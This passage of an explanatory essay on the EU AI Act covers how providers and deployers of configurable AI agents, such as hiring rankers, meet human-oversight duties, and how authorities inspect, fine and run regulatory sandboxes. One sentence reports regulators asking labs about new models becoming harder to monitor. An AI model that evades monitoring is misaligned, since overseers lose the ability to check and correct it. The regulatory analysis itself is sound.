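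The proportionate reading has at least as much support in the text. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and overseers need the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Paragraph 3 also requires the provider to identify the measures before the system goes on the market. No user has configured anything by then, so the legislators can hardly have expected separate measures for each user's version. They did want every result checked for biometric identification, and they wrote that requirement into the Act. Article 43(4) also lets a provider assess some future changes to a learning system in advance.

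These arguments do not excuse a provider that set no limits on configuration. The argument from timing works for a slider with a tested range, because the provider could plan for every position on it. It is much weaker for an empty text box, because the design that all users share is little help in predicting what a particular agent will do. Proportionality can also increase the provider's work, since a configuration that raises the risk calls for stronger measures. The word "effectively" in paragraph 1 is not qualified by proportionality.

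Judging from the wording, authorities will therefore most likely apply the proportionate reading to versions within tested limits and require separate evidence for the rest. The retailer could rely on the vendor's tests for recruiters who stay within those limits, if it also keeps a record of their settings and has someone check the results. A university whose group leaders write their own criteria would need evidence for each version that changes who gets an interview, or for groups of versions that it has shown to behave alike.

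A company that wants to be safe under both readings can prepare for the strict one without testing every configuration in advance. If it can reconstruct any configuration, rerun old cases through it and show who reviewed the results, it can produce separate evidence for the few an authority asks about.

### Inspections, orders and fines

National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules. The main exception is that the Commission's AI Office supervises companies that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model. If the engineering firm's assistant came from such a company, the AI Office would deal with the vendor, and a national authority would probably deal with the firm. Two authorities could then examine the same assistant, one for its design and the other for its use.

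According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the authorities can demand documentation, datasets and, under certain conditions, source code. They can also carry out unannounced inspections, enter business premises and acquire a product to take it apart. An inspector could therefore obtain a copy of a ranking tool and test how it behaves at unusual settings.

Authorities will also learn of problems through complaints and incident reports. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, although the Act gives individuals no right to sue a company for breaking it. Providers must report serious incidents, which include breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. A discriminatory weighting could qualify, but the vendor may not know about it unless the employer reports it. The paper adds that the cause of an incident with an agent can be hard to establish, because the model, the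 tools and the settings may all have contributed. A saved configuration would make the cause easier to establish.

If an authority finds a breach, it can order the company to correct the breach, restrict the system's availability, or have the system withdrawn or recalled. It can also ask other companies to cut off access to the interface through which customers use the system. For a configurable system, a narrower order will often fit better, such as locking a slider, removing a tool or suspending one group of versions. Companies that can make such changes quickly have a better argument against a complete withdrawal. Deployers as well as providers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching the oversight duties.

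There is no enforcement practice yet under Articles 14 and 26, but the AI Office has started to use its powers over general-purpose models. Uuk cites a report that the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments and safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. After a failure, an employer might face similar questions about what it learned, as well as what its documents said beforehand.

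### How much authorities can check

Authorities will have few staff to use these powers. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units, not all of which enforce the Act. A German draft law provided for 100 posts at the national authority, which would also run a help desk and a test programme. Pay is another obstacle, since senior technical staff at the AI Office earn a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute.

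Limited staff make the strict reading difficult for authorities too. As an invented example, suppose a national authority has 20 inspectors who each work 1,600 hours a year, and examining a system's common design takes 80 hours. They could inspect 400 systems a year. If they also spent eight hours on each of 40 configurations per system, the number would fall to 80. With 1,000 configurations per system, it would be fewer than four. Any authority would have to work from samples, and it would probably choose them based on complaints and gaps in the documents.

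Companies can also approach an authority before anything goes wrong. By 2 August 2027, four months before the high-risk rules apply to recruitment, each member state should have at least one regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test AI systems under an authority's supervision. A hiring vendor could bring its slider, its proposed range and a plan for choosing which configurations to test, and find out whether the authority considers the plan sufficient. Under Article 57, a participant that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not face fines under the Act for infringements during the test. The authority's answer would not bind authorities in other countries, but it could be the first official view on how many versions of a configurable system a company has to test.
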